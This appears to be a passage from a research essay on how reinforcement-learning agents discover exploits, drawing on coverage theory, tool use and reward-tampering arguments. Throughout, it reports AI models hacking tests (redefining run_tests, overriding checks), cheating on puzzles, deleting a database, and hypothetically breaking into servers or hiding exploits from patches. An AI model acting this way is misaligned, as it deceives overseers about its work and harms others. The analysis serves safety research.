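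Over a varied set of problems, the average improves more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports measurements in which the chance that every attempt fails drops exponentially with $k$ on each single problem, while the average over problems follows a power law. The easy problems fall quickly, and the remaining failures are increasingly on the hard ones. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the derivation. Suppose that the density of problems with a small success chance $p$ is $c\,p^{\alpha-1}$. For large $k$, the share still unsolved is then

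$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\, c\,p^{\alpha-1}\, dp \approx c\,\Gamma(\alpha)\,k^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma(\alpha)$ is a constant that depends only on $\alpha$. Halving the failures takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many attempts. If $\alpha = 0.3$, for example, each halving takes ten times as many.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) adds two limits. Some problems are beyond a model's ability, however many attempts it makes. Attempts by the same model are also correlated. A success rate of 1 per cent could mean that each attempt has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of success, in which case at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 63 per cent of the time. It could also mean that the model always solves one problem in a hundred and always fails on the rest, in which case 100 attempts are no better than one.

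A slow rise in the average success rate is not very reassuring about harm, because an attacker needs to break into only the weakest target. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts on each of 1,000 servers. 999 of them are practically impossible to enter, but the other has a flaw that gives each attempt a 1 per cent chance of success. The agent then has about a 63 per cent chance of getting into a server, even though its average success rate per server is only about 0.06 per cent.

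Repeated sampling can make reward hacking common without any further training. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a developer generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. If one response in a thousand contains an exploit that outscores everything else, choosing the best of a thousand selects an exploit 63 per cent of the time. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with 800 prompts and 12,600 responses to each. An existing reward model gave each response a "gold" score as a stand-in for the true reward, and the researchers trained the proxies on preferences derived from that model. Hacking was worse when the proxy was trained on fewer examples. In some cases, the gold score fell from the start as the number of responses grew.

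*SpecBench* tested a related use of compute, in which agents repeatedly revised a program after seeing the visible test results. More revisions did not reliably close the gap between scores on the visible and hidden tests, and the worst cases often got worse.

### Attempts by deployed copies

If a million copies of the software agent each do a thousand tasks a year, together they do a billion. A harm that needs to happen only once could result from any one of them. An action with a one-in-a-billion chance per task would occur about once a year, whether or not anybody learned from it.

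Most of these attempts don't count towards $N$ for learning. Suppose one copy breaks into another firm's server and passes its tests with the stolen solution. If its developers never train on that session, the network's parameters stay the same and the other copies are no more likely to break in than before. The billion attempts are then a billion separate searches. They become one search only if somebody records the success, scores it and uses it to update the policy, and even then a single success usually changes the probabilities only slightly.

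Developers could easily close this loop by accident. If they collect the sessions with the highest test scores and train the next version on them, the data will include the break-in along with thousands of honest repairs. Even without training, an agent can keep a success by writing it down. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, models that carried a memory from one game to the next tended to keep cheating once they had started. If many copies share such notes, all of them can use one copy's discovery without having to search for it again.

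### What compute can't speed up

Faster processors can't speed up trials whose consequences take time to appear in the outside world. If the consequences take a month to appear and a developer runs a thousand copies at once, it gets 12,000 trials a year. That gives a blind learner a search reach of about 3 actions at $b = 18$ and about 14 at $b = 2$, but a learner that gets each step right nine times in ten still reaches 89. Much like small budgets in general, slow trials protect strongly against blind learners but only weakly against informed ones.

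Compute also can't supply feedback that nobody collects. Pan and colleagues point out that in areas such as traffic control or pandemic policy, the true reward may be visible only occasionally or not at all. A missing proxy reward, however, can prevent harm. If a break-in brings a benefit only months after the trial ends, and the score never reflects that benefit, training won't reinforce the break-in.

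Usually, however, the proxy can be measured sooner than the real goal. Yao and colleagues note that developers need rewards they can calculate with little compute for huge numbers of responses, which favours simple checks over measures of real correctness. The software agent gets its test count within seconds, while the company may need months to find out whether the program works for its customers. Five times as much compute lets the developers collect five times as many test counts, but it doesn't shorten the wait for customers' results.

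## What pretrained knowledge changes

A language model's pretraining data includes code, manuals and arguments between programmers, so a software agent built on one can recognize a test script and rarely types a nonsensical command, even before it has received any reward. Pretraining makes legitimate fixes possible, but it also makes some exploits likely enough to appear within an afternoon of training. For such an agent, an exploit's length matters less than its probability under the base model.

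### Coverage

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, turn this idea into a theorem. A model receives a prompt $x$ and produces a response $y$, which for the software agent could be all the commands in a trial. The base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives that response probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Training aims for the policy $\pi^*$ that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The coverage coefficient compares the two policies:

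$$C = \sup_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

"Sup" means the largest value over all prompts and responses. If the best policy gives some response half the time and the base model gives it once in 2,000 attempts, the ratio for that response is 1,000. Informally, $C$ is the number of responses one has to draw from the base model before a high reward appears by chance. Its role for pretrained models is similar to that of the effective horizon for learners that start with random play.

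The theorem says that a learner must draw a number of responses on the order of at least

$$\min\{C,\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. It covers any algorithm that uses the model only by sampling from it, even if the algorithm may also sample from partly trained versions. Like the bound for blind search, it describes the worst case, so some tasks with poor coverage may still be easy. The proof also assumes a simple type of policy, roughly a network in which only the last layer learns.

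Foster and colleagues distinguish how much computation an algorithm needs from how many reward measurements it needs. For an existing algorithm called XPO, the number of reward measurements does not depend on coverage, because XPO is designed to seek out informative responses. But nobody knows how to carry out its updates efficiently. In the worst case, poor coverage therefore requires a lot of computation, but it does not necessarily require many reward measurements.

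The theorem holds even if the reward is misspecified. If the reward is the number of passing tests, $\pi^*$ is the policy that passes the most tests. Suppose that rewriting the tests is the only sure way to pass them all. Then $C$ is roughly one divided by the probability that the base model rewrites them. An exploit that the base model produces once in a thousand attempts takes about a thousand attempts to find, regardless of how many commands it requires.

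The second term in the bound comes from the penalty, which can offer some protection of its own. The best policy under the penalty is the base model with each response reweighted by its reward $r$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If rewards are never negative, $Z(x)$ is at least 1, so no response can become more than $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ times as probable as it was before training. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that limit is about 22,000. An exploit with a base probability of one in a billion stays below about one in 45,000, even after perfect training. But if the exploit starts at one in a thousand and nothing else earns a reward, its probability rises to about 96 per cent.

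If honest solutions earn as much reward as the exploit, their probabilities keep the same ratio as in the base model. This is another reason models often stay honest on tasks they can do. However, the penalty is optional, and a developer who wants large improvements has a reason to make it weak.

### A twenty-step exploit

Suppose an exploit takes 20 specific commands and earns nothing until the last one. A learner with a 1 in 18 chance of getting each command right needs about $18^{20}$ trials, or $10^{25}$, to expect one success. If pretraining raises the chance to 1 in 2, the number falls to $2^{20}$, or about a million. A training run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, with 5.3 million trials, would then include the exploit about five times.

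But a language model is unlikely to be equally unsure at every step. Most commands in a break-in are ordinary ones for listing folders, reading files and sending requests. Suppose the first of the 20 commands, which departs from the honest task, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming out right, and each of the other 19 has a 9 in 10 chance once the agent has taken that first step. The agent then needs about 7,400 trials. If a hint in the prompt or a few examples in the training data raise the chance of the first step to 1 in 10, it needs about 74.

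Exploring step by step can also reduce the computation needed. Foster and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, a learner can replace coverage of whole responses with coverage of single tokens. In the first case above, the relevant ratio would be 18 instead of $18^{20}$. The assumptions are demanding. The learner must be able to return to any partial response and continue from there, as in the cliff walk with restarts. The best reward still achievable (after the penalty) must also be a linear function of known features of the partial response. For a server with an unknown flaw, we have no reason to expect such a function to be available.

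### Minecraft from human video

DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, but only after researchers made blocks easier to break. An earlier paper, *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker et al., 2022), kept the normal mouse and keyboard controls, at 20 actions a second, and gave its agent human knowledge instead.

Online videos of Minecraft show what players saw but not which keys they pressed. The researchers therefore trained one model on a small set of recordings that included the key presses, to infer the action that led from one frame to the next. They used this model to label a huge collection of online videos, and trained a second model to imitate the labelled play. They then trained the second model by reward.

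OpenAI compared the result with the same reinforcement learning started from a randomly initialised network. The random network earned almost no reward, never learned to collect logs and only rarely collected sticks. Making diamond tools takes people about 24,000 actions, and the pretrained agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent of its ten-minute trials. It collected the items leading up to the pickaxe about as reliably as people do.

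Breaking a block illustrates the difference in coverage. It requires holding down a button for hundreds of steps, which random play almost never does. A model of human play has learned that someone who is holding the button usually keeps holding it. If the model continues with probability 0.99 at each step, it will hold the button for 400 steps about 1.8 per cent of the time.

Pretraining made it much easier to get from one reward to the next. But OpenAI rewarded both agents for each item in the sequence, so this isn't evidence that pretraining makes partial credit unnecessary. Baker and colleagues described such tasks as impossible to learn from scratch by reinforcement learning, though DreamerV3's results have since weakened that claim.

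A model that imitates sensible human players can still learn useless behavior from a bad reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that an agent trained with reinforcement learning directly from the general video model did not learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe. The paper attributes this failure to a subtly deceptive reward. The researchers suspected that the agent was failing to actually craft items, a problem the paper calls "phantom crafting".

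### Hacks that training amplifies

An exploit that is rare before training can spread quickly. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen 3 4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on programming problems that it could also pass by replacing the function that ran the tests. The prompt included the function's name but not the fact that the model could redefine it. Before training, the model hacked the tests or tried to in 0.09 per cent of its responses. After 80 to 100 updates, hacks outnumbered correct solutions. By the end of training, the model hacked the tests on about 79 per cent of the evaluation problems.

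The numbers fit the idea of coverage well. Each update used 256 attempts, so at the starting rate the first attempt at a hack should appear after four or five updates, and 80 updates should contain about 18 such attempts. Even if some fail, the rest earn reward, which makes further hacks more likely. A program typing at random would need about $6 \times 10^{17}$ attempts to produce just the nine characters of the function's name, *run_tests*.

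The model still replaced the function when the researchers gave it other names during evaluation, so the model had learned more than a fixed string.

Developers can accidentally make an exploit more likely when they prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions to their arithmetic puzzle and kept those that passed the test. o4-mini occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer, and its successful cheats were kept because they also passed. About 1.2 per cent of the 15,599 remaining examples, fewer than 200, were hacks.

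The researchers then fine-tuned models that had not learned to hack from reward alone, training them to imitate these examples. The models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but most began to exploit the test within 100 updates. Two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, reached hacking rates of 80 to 90 per cent during training and more than 96 per cent in the final evaluation. They also got worse at solving the puzzle honestly.

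A rough calculation shows why so few examples could be enough. A model that imitated the examples perfectly would cheat in 1.2 per cent of its attempts, so about 18 per cent of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one cheat. Because o4-mini cheated on problems it couldn't solve, the examples may also have taught the models to cheat on hard problems, where a cheat is most likely to be the only success in its group.

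The examples also influenced which exploit the models learned. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B cheated almost entirely by overriding the check in the test file. The 3-billion-parameter model described earlier, which learned from reward alone to change the puzzle's target, never edited the test file.

Fine-tuning on hacks was neither necessary for a model to learn to hack nor always sufficient. Two models had learned without it. Even with it, Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever hacked, and two smaller models had hacking rates below 20 per cent. When the researchers raised the share of hacks to between 5 and 20 per cent in sets of 2,000 examples, three small models learned to hack. One of them reached a hacking rate of about 80 per cent at every share tested, and got there sooner when the share was higher.

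EleutherAI tried many variations of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and had much more trouble getting them to hack. Hacking increased about five times more slowly than honest performance, unless the prompt told the models to look for exploits. Some apparent hacks were just faulty programs that passed incomplete tests.

A further experiment suggests that the models lacked the tendency to use exploits more than the ability to find them. The researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 other types. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 per cent of the new ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 per cent of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5 per cent.

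Coverage therefore depends on what the base model knows, how it tends to use that knowledge and how the prompt is worded. For Qwen, one instruction made exploits at least seven times as common. A developer who measures a low rate of hacking with one prompt can't assume the rate will stay low with another.

Researchers can also supply the knowledge on purpose. In a November 2025 study, Anthropic gave models knowledge of hacks before training them by reward. Such an experiment can show what a model does once it knows about an exploit, but not how long an uninformed model would take to find one.

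### When imitation protects

Pretraining can make strange exploits harder to find than they are for a learner that acts at random, because it makes behaviour more human, and most human behaviour doesn't exploit bugs in a simulator. Suppose an exploit in a game consists of five button presses that no human player would make. A learner that picks among 18 buttons at random hits the sequence about once in 1.9 million tries. A learner that imitates people and gives each of those presses a one in a thousand chance hits it about once in $10^{15}$ tries.

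The same preference for ordinary actions should reduce accidents. An agent that has read a database's manual is much less likely to delete the database while exploring than one that tries every command. But it can also write a valid deletion request when it misjudges the situation, as the PocketOS agent did.

This protection is weakest for exploits that people use themselves. Programmers switch off failing tests, write special cases to meet a deadline and copy solutions from elsewhere, and they leave traces of this in public code. A base model that imitates programmers will sometimes do the same. Break-ins are probably rarer in the data than doctored tests, but security researchers publish detailed accounts of break-ins to help others prevent them.

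Reward can also weaken the protection over time. Imitation sets only the starting probabilities, and developers choose how strongly to penalize drift from them. For example, the Qwen model that replaced its test function wrote honest code almost every time at the start of reward training.

### Sharpening and new skills

Reinforcement learning might mostly sharpen a language model, so that it does reliably what it used to do occasionally. It might also teach the model to do things it couldn't do before. If training only sharpens, it cannot produce a harmful strategy that the base model was incapable of.

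Researchers still dispute how much training sharpens abilities the base model already has and how much it teaches new ones. Foster and colleagues say that researchers understand little about which properties a base model needs for new behaviour to emerge. One way to investigate is to give the base model and the trained model many attempts at the same problem. If the base model solves it once in a thousand attempts and the trained model solves it every time, training has sharpened an existing ability. If only the trained model ever solves it, it has probably learned something new.

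Common methods seem better suited to sharpening. PPO and similar algorithms explore passively, by sampling from the current policy. Foster and colleagues argue that such methods are unlikely to come up by chance with a proof that is both novel and correct. These methods should also be unlikely to find a novel break-in by chance.

EleutherAI's results from fine-tuning without reinforcement learning are mostly consistent with this. Fine-tuning made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. There were a few exceptions, including an exploit in which a program replaces functions with mock versions. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B showed some ability to use it only after fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning examples did not include that type of exploit.

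If training only sharpens the base model's existing behavior, developers could look for dangerous exploits in advance by sampling from the base model, but they would need a great many samples. If 100,000 attempts contain no exploit, developers can be 95 per cent confident only that the exploit rate is below about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a training run of 5.3 million trials would still include about 160 exploits. A check that finds no exploits is therefore weak evidence of safety unless it uses roughly as many attempts as the training run, and the right prompts.

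Sharpening is also enough to cause harm. Raising a break-in's success rate from one in 100,000 attempts to one in two turns a minor concern into a serious problem, even if the model has learned no new skill.

For long strategies, the distinction between sharpening existing skills and learning new ones blurs. A language model gives every sequence of commands some probability, so even an exploit with a probability of $10^{-25}$ is formally within its repertoire. In practice, such an exploit will appear only if training can build it up from parts. If each part brings some reward, training can make the parts common one after another, and many rounds of sharpening can produce what looks like a new skill.

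### Strategies nobody has tried

The argument's first premise was that a reward learner shows only behaviour that it has found. All the learners so far fit this premise, because they had to produce an exploit at least once before training could reinforce it. A learner that can reason about its reward may not have to. If the software agent knows that its score depends on the test scripts, it can work out that changing them will raise the score, and do so on its first attempt.

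Such planning still involves searching, but in the learner's predictions instead of the real environment, as in PlaNet. A language model can do something similar in words by proposing a step, considering what would follow and rejecting the step if the result looks bad. These failed attempts use some computation, but they don't break anything, lock accounts or alert an administrator. Detection seemed the most robust protection against learning on real systems, but here it applies only to the plans that the learner carries out.

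Planning can also make up for missing partial credit. In the six-hurdle break-in, a learner that gets no sign of progress has to clear every hurdle in a single trial. A learner that understands the plan can tell that it has found the right server without being rewarded for it. If it can keep its position and work on the next hurdle, the number of trials it needs falls as much as if developers had rewarded every hurdle. The third premise, that harmful strategies earn nothing until they are complete, may therefore be true of the reward but offer little protection.

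Errors accumulate in long plans. If the learner predicts each step correctly 95 per cent of the time and cannot correct mistakes along the way, a plan of 20 steps works 36 per cent of the time and a plan of 50 steps about 8 per cent. Those chances would still be much better than those of blind search. An agent that checks the result of each step and revises its plan can do better.

Some evidence suggests that language models can choose an exploit without first practising it. In Ghosh's experiments, the model sometimes cheated before it had run any tests. When o4-mini cheated on the arithmetic puzzle, it was writing examples for other models and got no reward from the puzzle's test. However, these models may have learned to cheat on similar tasks in earlier training, so they could be generalizing rather than planning, and it is difficult to tell which from behaviour alone.

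### Would a learner try to get its reward?

An agent may be able to plan a way to the reward without being motivated to follow it. An argument that AI safety researchers have debated since 2022 holds that reinforcement learning usually won't produce agents that care about reward, because a policy gradient reinforces whatever led to the reward. If a cleaning robot earns a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. Training doesn't automatically strengthen thoughts about reward, because they played no part in the behaviour.

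Exploration then becomes the obstacle. Suppose a button in the next room would give the robot unlimited reward. Training can make pressing the button a habit only if the robot presses it at least once. Its designers won't build it to try everything, because a robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself. A sufficiently perceptive robot might even avoid the button on purpose, much as a person might refuse an addictive drug, because it could foresee that pressing the button would change what it wants and leave the rubbish on the floor.

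If this is right, it supports the claim that early learners are harmless, and that support doesn't depend on computational limits. A learner could be able to tamper with its reward and still never do so.

The argument is explicitly about model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy without learning to predict the consequences of actions. Its proponents at first assumed that thoughts about reward would be absent early in training, but they have since acknowledged that pretraining undermines this assumption. A language model's pretraining data includes text about rewards, test scores and reinforcement learning, so the model can produce a thought such as "the grader checks only these three cases" in its first trial. If the thought helps the model score well, training will reinforce the thought along with the action.

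Critics also object that the learner need not explore anything unusual, because the reward and the task already diverge in ordinary training. Whenever the reward is imperfect, a learner can score well in some trials without completing the task properly. In those trials, a policy that tracks what gets rewarded will score higher than one that aims only to do the task, so training will favour it. Defenders reply that a higher score doesn't explain how training would reach such a policy from its starting point.

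Another objection is that an agent that can foresee how a reward would change it has a good model of its environment, including the reward. If it chose actions by their predicted reward, it would go and get that reward. The defenders' robot makes sense only if something other than predicted reward guides its choices.

Learners that use a model of the world often have such a guide. They can't predict every plan to its end, so they learn from past experience to estimate how promising a situation is. After a few successes, a learner might come to value completed tasks, reward or both. A part of the reward function that has never been triggered hasn't yet influenced what the learner values, so even a model-based learner can overlook an exploit that it understands in principle.

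Some researchers nevertheless consider model-based learners the more dangerous kind. They point out that programs based on reinforcement learning or search have long exploited flaws in their scoring rules, and that this did no serious damage because the programs knew nothing about the world outside a game or simulator. Programmers could also patch each flaw once they found it, but an agent that can predict the patch may hide the exploit. These researchers think language models have been safer so far because they mostly imitate people, and that heavier training by reward would reduce that advantage.

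When rewards are misspecified, the debate about a learner's ultimate goal matters somewhat less than it appears to. A goal of making the tests pass is enough to lead the software agent to rewrite them, even if it doesn't value reward for its own sake. That goal is very close to what its training reinforced.

### Six assumptions about advanced agents

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives the most explicit argument that a planning agent would tamper with its reward. It considers an idealised agent that must infer its goal from its observations. The agent's designers send a large reward when something about the world satisfies them. The agent may conclude that its goal is whatever satisfied them, or that its goal is for the reward to be sent. No observation can refute the second, since the reward arrives in either case. The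 agent therefore has a reason to take control of the process that delivers the reward.

In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen defends the six assumptions behind the paper's conclusion. In simplified form, they are:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at coming up with hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
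3. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical reward signal.
4. It can test that hypothesis against the intended goal at little cost.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent at a game that it is possible to win.

The fifth and sixth assumptions extend the argument from an agent that has a motive to one that succeeds against human opposition. Cohen does not expect human-level AI to threaten humanity's existence, except by helping to create something more advanced. His argument is therefore compatible with the claim that early learners won't cause a catastrophe. But it gives little reason to expect that they won't cause smaller harms, because an agent can take control of a test script without having to overcome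 human opposition.

Pretraining affects several of the assumptions. It gives a learner hypotheses that it would otherwise have to develop from its own trials. It also weakens one of the most likely exceptions to the third assumption. An agent that has seen only chessboards would probably favour the hypothesis that reward comes from winning at chess, since a description of the computer running the game would be far more complicated. Cohen expects most advanced agents to start from pretrained models of the real world that already include computers and their memory.

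Cohen accepts that training a policy to stay close to imitating humans could make the second assumption false. An agent trained this way might not run an experiment that no human would run, even if the results would be valuable to it. He thinks such training works well while learners are weaker than people, but expects it to become much less useful once they are generally stronger. The fourth assumption is doubtful for agents that care only about the near future, because time spent on an experiment makes them give up a larger share of the reward they could get.

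Cohen also replies to the claim that agents won't try to get reward. He imagines an agent that must play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use its first few attempts to find out what produces reward and then pursue that. An agent that performs well in many new settings must therefore be able to pursue reward deliberately, and he sees no reason why it would do so only in games. Critics answer that a player can try hard for a high score without wanting points from cheating. The example seems to show that a versatile learner needs to investigate its reward, but not that it would accept reward from any source.

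For the software agent, the experiment in the fourth assumption could take very little effort. The agent can change one expected answer, run the tests and see whether the count goes up. This doesn't require great intelligence, and a pretrained model is likely to predict the result without running the experiment.

Breaking into another firm's server is different because it requires some information that the agent can't find in its training data or deduce from it. If the server has a random eight-character password, there are about $7 \times 10^{15}$ possibilities, and the best planner's first guess is no more likely to be right than a random one. The agent can learn from pretraining that people reuse passwords and sometimes leave them in configuration files, but it still needs access to those files.

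## What tools and broad access change

A single shell command can replace many smaller actions. When the software agent runs the tests, it makes one decision, and an existing program opens the files, performs each check and counts the passes. Search reach is measured in decisions, so a tool can bring a long strategy within reach without more trials.

### Tools as options

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) uses the word "option" for a course of action that a learner can choose in one decision. An option has three parts. The initiation set contains the situations in which the learner can choose the option, the policy picks the actions while the option runs, and the termination condition gives the probability that the option stops in each situation. For example, an option for opening a door is available wherever there is a door. Its policy reaches for the knob, grasps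 it and turns it, and the option ends once the door is open. An ordinary action counts as an option that always lasts one step, so a learner can mix single actions with longer options.

A tool call fits this description fairly well. The agent can run the test command whenever it has a shell, the program's code determines the steps, and the call ends when the program returns its output. Sutton and colleagues also let a learner interrupt an option as soon as a better one appears. That safeguard offers little protection against a call as fast as the one at PocketOS, which deleted a database in nine seconds.

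Their main example is a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. The learner can move one cell at a time, and a third of its moves go in the wrong direction. In each room it also has two options, each of which takes it to one of the exits. The researchers used a planning method that starts from the goal and works outwards, calculating how good each cell is. With single moves, the method advanced one cell per round. With the hallway options, it produced a complete and optimal plan after two rounds.

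That goal was in a hallway. When the researchers moved it to the middle of a room, none of the hallway options ended there, so the planner could not solve the problem with them alone and needed single moves for the last few cells. Similarly, a tool shortens only the strategies that pass through the states it leads to.

### Fewer steps, more choices

Every added tool also gives the learner one more way to go wrong. In the earlier example of a 20-step exploit, a blind learner with 18 actions to choose from faced about $10^{25}$ sequences. Adding 50 tools gives it 68 options per step. If four tool calls can complete the exploit, the learner faces $68^4$, or about $2 \times 10^7$, four-step sequences.

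With 5.3 million trials, the learner would hit the right four calls about once in four training runs on average. If the number of trials grew fivefold a year, a developer would reach one expected success per run in less than a year, compared with about 26 years without the tools.

The tools help this much because each call replaces five actions. In general, suppose that $K$ tools join $A$ existing actions and shorten the strategy from $L$ steps to $l$. There are then fewer sequences to search only if

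$$(A+K)^l < A^L$$

For 18 actions and 50 tools, the strategy has to shrink by nearly a third before the learner gains anything.

| Options per step | Steps needed | Possible sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 20 | $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 68 | 4 | $2.1 \times 10^{7}$ |
| 68 | 13 | $6.7 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 68 | 14 | $4.5 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 68 | 20 | $4.5 \times 10^{36}$ |

The last row describes 50 tools that are useless for this exploit. They make each trial about 350 billion times less likely to succeed.

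Several sequences may lead to the same goal, which the table ignores. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, add up the chances of all of them. They imagine a learner that picks options at random and gives up with probability $\delta$ at each step. From a starting state $s$, it succeeds with probability

$$q(s) = \sum_{\sigma} \left(\frac{1-\delta}{|A|}\right)^{|\sigma|}$$

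where each $\sigma$ is a sequence that reaches the goal, $|\sigma|$ is its length and $|A|$ is the number of options. A new tool adds short sequences to the sum, but it also increases $|A|$, which makes every existing term smaller. Li and colleagues prove that in some environments, adding fixed sequences of actions as tools always makes exploration harder.

They find that tools help less when the solutions are hard to compress, meaning that they share few patterns a tool could capture. A combination lock with a random code is an extreme case. However the learner bundles its button presses, each trial tests at most one code, so on average it does no better than guessing. Break-ins seem to lie in between. Many reuse the same steps, which security testers have packaged into tools, but a flaw that exists on only one server is more like the lock.

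Tools also help a learner find its first success more than they help it learn from that success. Li and colleagues estimate the difficulty of learning from experience as the number of options multiplied by the length of the shortest solution. In the example above, tools reduce this product only from 360 to 272, but they reduce the number of sequences to search by a factor of about $10^{18}$.

Extra choices mostly slow down learners that search blindly. A pretrained agent's training data covers common tools, and it rarely calls an irrelevant one, so adding 50 more tools hardly raises its branching factor. If it gets each of the four calls right half the time, it needs about 16 trials to succeed at all four in one attempt.

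### Searching by program

A learner that can write and run code doesn't need someone else to have packaged the right steps. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give the example of checking ten million numbers one by one. A language model that writes out its reasoning would need far more text than it can hold, because it has to cover every number, while a program with a loop takes only a few dozen tokens. In the search-reach formula, using code this way lowers $d$, the number of steps the learner itself has to get right.

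Lin and Xu also prove that the difference can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a solution includes a string of $m$ bits that only a certain program can compute. A model that can run the program gets the string in one call, while a model without it has to guess and succeeds with probability $2^{-m}$, or about $10^{-77}$ for 256 bits. The proof treats the program as an idealised black box whose output nobody could work out without running it, so it doesn't show how often real tasks are like this.

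The result bears on the dispute about whether training only sharpens what a base model can already do. Lin and Xu accept that this is largely true of models that only write text, but argue that tools remove the limit. A developer who samples from a base model to look for dangerous exploits should therefore give it the same tools the finished agent will have.

In Lin and Xu's experiments on competition mathematics, a model with a Python interpreter clearly outperformed the same kind of model without one when both had many attempts per problem. The advantage extended to problems that depend more on insight than on calculation. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) also reports a substantial gain overall, but very little improvement on geometry. Even code that failed to run sometimes led to a correct answer, because the failure made the model revise its work. An error message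 provides feedback that the final reward doesn't, and it can help a learner carry out a long strategy that earns nothing until the end.

A program can also run trials by itself, which raises $N$. The software agent could write a script that makes thousands of small changes to the faulty program and keeps whichever version passes the most tests. GenProg worked roughly this way, and such a script might find the same kinds of cheat. The script would need a way to check its candidates, such as the test scripts in the next folder. It couldn't use a hidden set of tests on another machine.

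A loop reduces the number of decisions a learner has to make, but the computer still has to run every step. At a million guesses a second, trying every possible eight-character password would take about 200 years, and most login pages stop accepting guesses after a few.

### Looking things up

Retrieval (searching the web or a collection of documents) mainly lowers the branching factor $b$. If someone has published a method, the agent can read the next step instead of having to discover it. Suppose a guide raises the chance of getting each step right from 1 in 2 to 99 in 100. A 20-step strategy that would have taken about a million trials then succeeds about four times in five.

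Lin and Xu extend their argument informally to search engines. A model needs a great many guesses to find a fact that is missing from its training data, but only one query if it can use a search engine. For example, if the other firm has accidentally posted its server's password online, the model can look it up instead of guessing. Pretraining could not have helped if the firm posted the password after the developers collected the training data.

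Retrieval makes some of the simplest cheats possible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that most of the reward hacks the company sees are shortcuts such as finding the answer on a public website or in a project's version history. It also describes a more elaborate hack, in which an agent that had to recreate a software package exploited an unknown weakness in its testing interface to reach the original package, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. The test-counting agent would have to perform a similar break-in, although OpenAI's agent stayed within its developer's own systems. The example shows that training can reinforce such a strategy, but not how much retrieval lowers the branching factor.

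### What broad access adds and removes

Some harms are impossible for an agent that can't reach their target. Marklund and colleagues define the attainability of an outcome as its highest probability under any policy. A sandbox is an isolated computer for running untrusted code. If the software agent works in a perfectly sealed one, the attainability of damage to another firm's server is zero however capable the agent is, but an internet connection raises it above zero.

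Each additional system a learner can access also adds possible exploits, which raises $M$. When $b = 2$, multiplying the number of exploits by a thousand adds about ten actions to the search reach. Broad access also makes single actions more dangerous, as the deletion at PocketOS showed.

This causes a problem for one proposed safeguard, which limits how many actions an agent may take before a human steps in. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) suggests that regulators allow sequences of $T$ actions only after good evidence that sequences of $T-1$ are safe. The reasoning resembles the argument that weak learners are harmless, because Osogami expects the number of dangerous sequences to grow with their length. But the proposal assumes that developers have already removed any action that is harmful by itself, which is hardly possible when the agent has a shell.

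Tools also make it unclear what counts as one action toward the limit. A limit of ten actions would stop an agent that needs 20 small actions but not one that does the same thing in four tool calls. Osogami acknowledges that the number of actions depends on how developers define an action, and suggests counting only those that affect the outside world. Even then, a single call can start a program that affects the outside world thousands of times.

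Broad access also makes learning by trial and error harder. A live network can't be reset, the agent risks being noticed, and feedback is less clear. A failed attempt may mean that the approach was wrong, that the target has changed or that an administrator has blocked the agent, and the agent often can't tell which.

These losses can outweigh the gain from additional targets. A blind learner with $b = 18$ and 5.3 million trials in a sandbox reaches about 5.4 actions. Suppose it moves to the internet, where it has a thousand times as many exploits to find but gets shut down after about a hundred attempts. Its reach falls to about 4 actions. At $b = 2$, the reach falls from 22 actions to 17. An agent that can plan loses much less because it needs fewer attempts.

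### Agents that share discoveries

A group of agents can recover much of what a single agent loses on a live network. Sharing raises $N$ from one agent's trials to the whole group's. It also lowers $d$, because the group needs to find only the next undiscovered step.

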